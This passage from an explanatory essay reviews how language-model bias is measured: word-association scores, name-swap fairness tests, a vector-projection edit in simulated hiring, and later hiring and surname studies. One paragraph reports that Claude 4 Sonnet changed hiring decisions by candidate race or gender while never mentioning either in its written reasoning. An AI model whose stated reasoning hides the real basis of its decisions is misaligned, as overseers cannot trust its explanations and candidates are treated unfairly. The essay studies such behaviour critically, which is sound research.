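But the scores may not measure racial bias. If the model reads "black" as a colour, pairing it with "grenade" isn't a judgement about people. When the researchers told the aligned 70B model to consider the words purely as colours, it scored 93.6%, nearly the same as the 91.4% without that instruction. When they replaced the words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, it linked the Black names with the negative word only 38.5% of the time. Sun and colleagues reply that an association counts as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial.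 This is a reasonable standard for text that people will see, but an association that meets it gives little reason to expect the model to treat a Black applicant worse.

The comparison with the unaligned model is also uncertain. A model that answered at random would score around 50% on an implicit prompt, and perhaps on an explicit one too. Models without alignment training often follow instructions poorly, so some of the rise from 64.1% may reflect the model expressing the same association more consistently. The researchers also tested their remedy on a model that lacked the original contrast. The aligned 8B version scored 61.1% on explicit prompts, not 8.1%.

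The fine-tuning result may have a simpler explanation. The examples fixed the meaning of two words, but they also contained statements about racial disparities at work, so the model may have learned to discuss discrimination whenever it saw the words together. Replacing the vectors is a cleaner test, but most of the bias score remained afterward.

Word-association prompts measure a model's output, not its representations. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) points out that implicit and explicit bias both appear in a model's output and differ in how openly the model expresses them. An implicit bias score therefore measures behaviour in an unusual task, and it needs separate evidence before anyone uses it to predict behaviour in another task.

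### Counterfactual fairness and the name swap

A more direct test of how a model treats people is to change the name on a job application and see whether the decision changes. It is a practical version of *counterfactual fairness*, which requires a program to make the same decision about a person as it would have made had that person belonged to another group. Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, measure violations as the average of

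|P(decision | x) − P(decision | x′)|

where x is the original text and x′ is the same text with the gendered words swapped.

The absolute value makes this stricter than comparing two groups' acceptance rates. Suppose a program reads 100 applications, and swapping the names turns ten acceptances into rejections and ten rejections into acceptances. The acceptance rates for the two sets of names are equal, but the decision depended on the name for 20 applicants.

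In another way, a swap is weaker than the full definition. A person who had grown up in another group might have attended a different college or had different first jobs. Swapping a name changes neither, so a program can pass the test while lowering the score of everyone from a college whose students are mostly Black.

Tokpo and colleagues found that two measures of behaviour can give different results for the same debiasing method. They applied three debiasing methods to language models before training them for classification tasks, including one on the occupation biographies. None of the methods significantly reduced the gap in true positive rates, but one, which projects a gender direction out of the vector for a whole text, significantly improved counterfactual fairness.

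### Removing race and gender directions in simulated hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested language models as recruiters. They changed the names and pronouns on real résumés from information technology workers and asked the models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt also told the model not to discriminate, in one of four wordings, and the results are averages over the four.

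In this simple setting, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points in all four open models tested. The researchers then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its public careers page. With Meta's description, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

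Reading the models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's race or gender, but never mentioned either in its written reasoning.

Instructions had failed, so Karvonen and Marks edited the open models' internal vectors while the models were running:

1. Using a separate set of artificial examples, compute the average vector for each group at each layer, and take the difference d between the two groups.
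2. Divide each coordinate of d by that coordinate's standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction u.
3. Let b be the midpoint between the two groups' average projections on u. At every layer and every word, replace the vector v with v − (u·v − b)u, so that its projection on u is always b.

They did this for race and for gender, and the remaining gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the résumés had no names and the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network. That test compared Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, with Georgetown and Emory. The directions must capture something more general than names, even though they came from examples that stated race or implied it by name.

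The edit lowered scores on a standard test of general knowledge by less than half a point for two of the models and by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. It also raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate in the realistic setting from 53.5% to 67.0%. Correcting bias probably explains only part of that increase, although Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to it. The largest gap they report is 12 points when averaged over the four wordings, though single wordings reached 15. Closing a 12-point gap by raising one half of the candidates to match the other half would raise the average by only 6 points. Doing this for both race and gender would add at most 12 points, which is less than the 13.5-point increase.

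These results are good evidence that changing a representation can change how a model treats people. They don't show that the edited vectors contain no information about race, and Karvonen and Marks don't claim this. The edit doesn't even guarantee equal group means. Suppose d is (1, 1) and the two coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 2. Then u is about (0.89, 0.45), and after the edit the group means still differ by (−0.2, 0.4), so a linear probe could tell the groups apart better than chance.

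The decisions improved anyway, because nobody retrained the rest of the model to use what was left. Likewise, most of LEACE's improvement on the biographies disappeared once the profession classifier was refitted. The hiring results therefore apply to the edited model as it stands, and can't be used to predict how a new classifier would use its vectors.

Sun and colleagues reduced a bias score by adding information about race, which seems to conflict with the hiring results. The difference between the tasks may explain this. A model that has to write "black" or "white" beside a word must use one of them, while a recruiter can ignore race completely. The direction of the hiring bias suggests another explanation, which is that alignment makes models favour disadvantaged groups whenever they detect race or gender. Removing that information would then stop them from overcompensating in hiring,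 but would also remove a safeguard in a word-association test. This would fit both sets of results, but neither team tested it.

### Tests from 2026

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a larger name-swap test on 14 models, with 24,024 pairs of applications for each. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 points. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names and four had no significant gap. Karvonen and Marks found bias in the same direction as those nine, but one older model is weak evidence of a reversal between generations.

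The study reports how many pairs received different decisions, so readers can compare the average gap with the stricter measure. A positive gap favours white-sounding names.

| Model | Gap in acceptance rates, percentage points | Pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | −0.67 | 2.3% |

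GPT-5.4-mini changed its decision three times as often as Gemma-4-31B when the name changed. It still counts as fair by the average gap between white-sounding and Black-sounding names, because only Gemma's gap is statistically significant. GPT-5.4-mini favoured the white-sounding name in 871 pairs and the Black-sounding name in 904, so these differences almost cancel in the average.

Some of those 1,775 changes may not be due to race. Each swap replaced a first name and a surname, and some models may react to any change of name. Such noise would produce an even split, but so would a model that favored white-sounding names for some jobs and Black-sounding names for others. Swapping one white-sounding name for another would help to separate these explanations, but Gao and colleagues report no such control.

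*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) used Chilean surnames that suggest social class to test whether a model's associations predict its decisions. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, first divided 100 probability points among possible social backgrounds for each surname. They then scored invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, with the same records presented under different surnames.

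Seven of the eight models gave significantly more high-status probability to elite surnames than to common ones, and the differences across all eight ranged from 6 to 62 points. The effects on decisions were tiny, and in five models they fell within a limit of 0.1 standard deviations that the study had set in advance. The other three results were less precise or close to the limit, with no consistent advantage for elite names. The correlation between association and effect on decisions across the eight models was 0.20.

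We can conclude very little from that correlation. With eight models, its 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, and a measure can't predict differences in how the models treat people if they hardly differ. The associations also came from the models' answers, as with Sun and colleagues' prompts, and not from their vectors.

Gemini 3.6 Flash had the largest association, 62 points, but it was one of the five models whose decisions stayed within the limit. So a strong association does not always lead to unequal decisions, at least when the records contain relevant evidence about each candidate.
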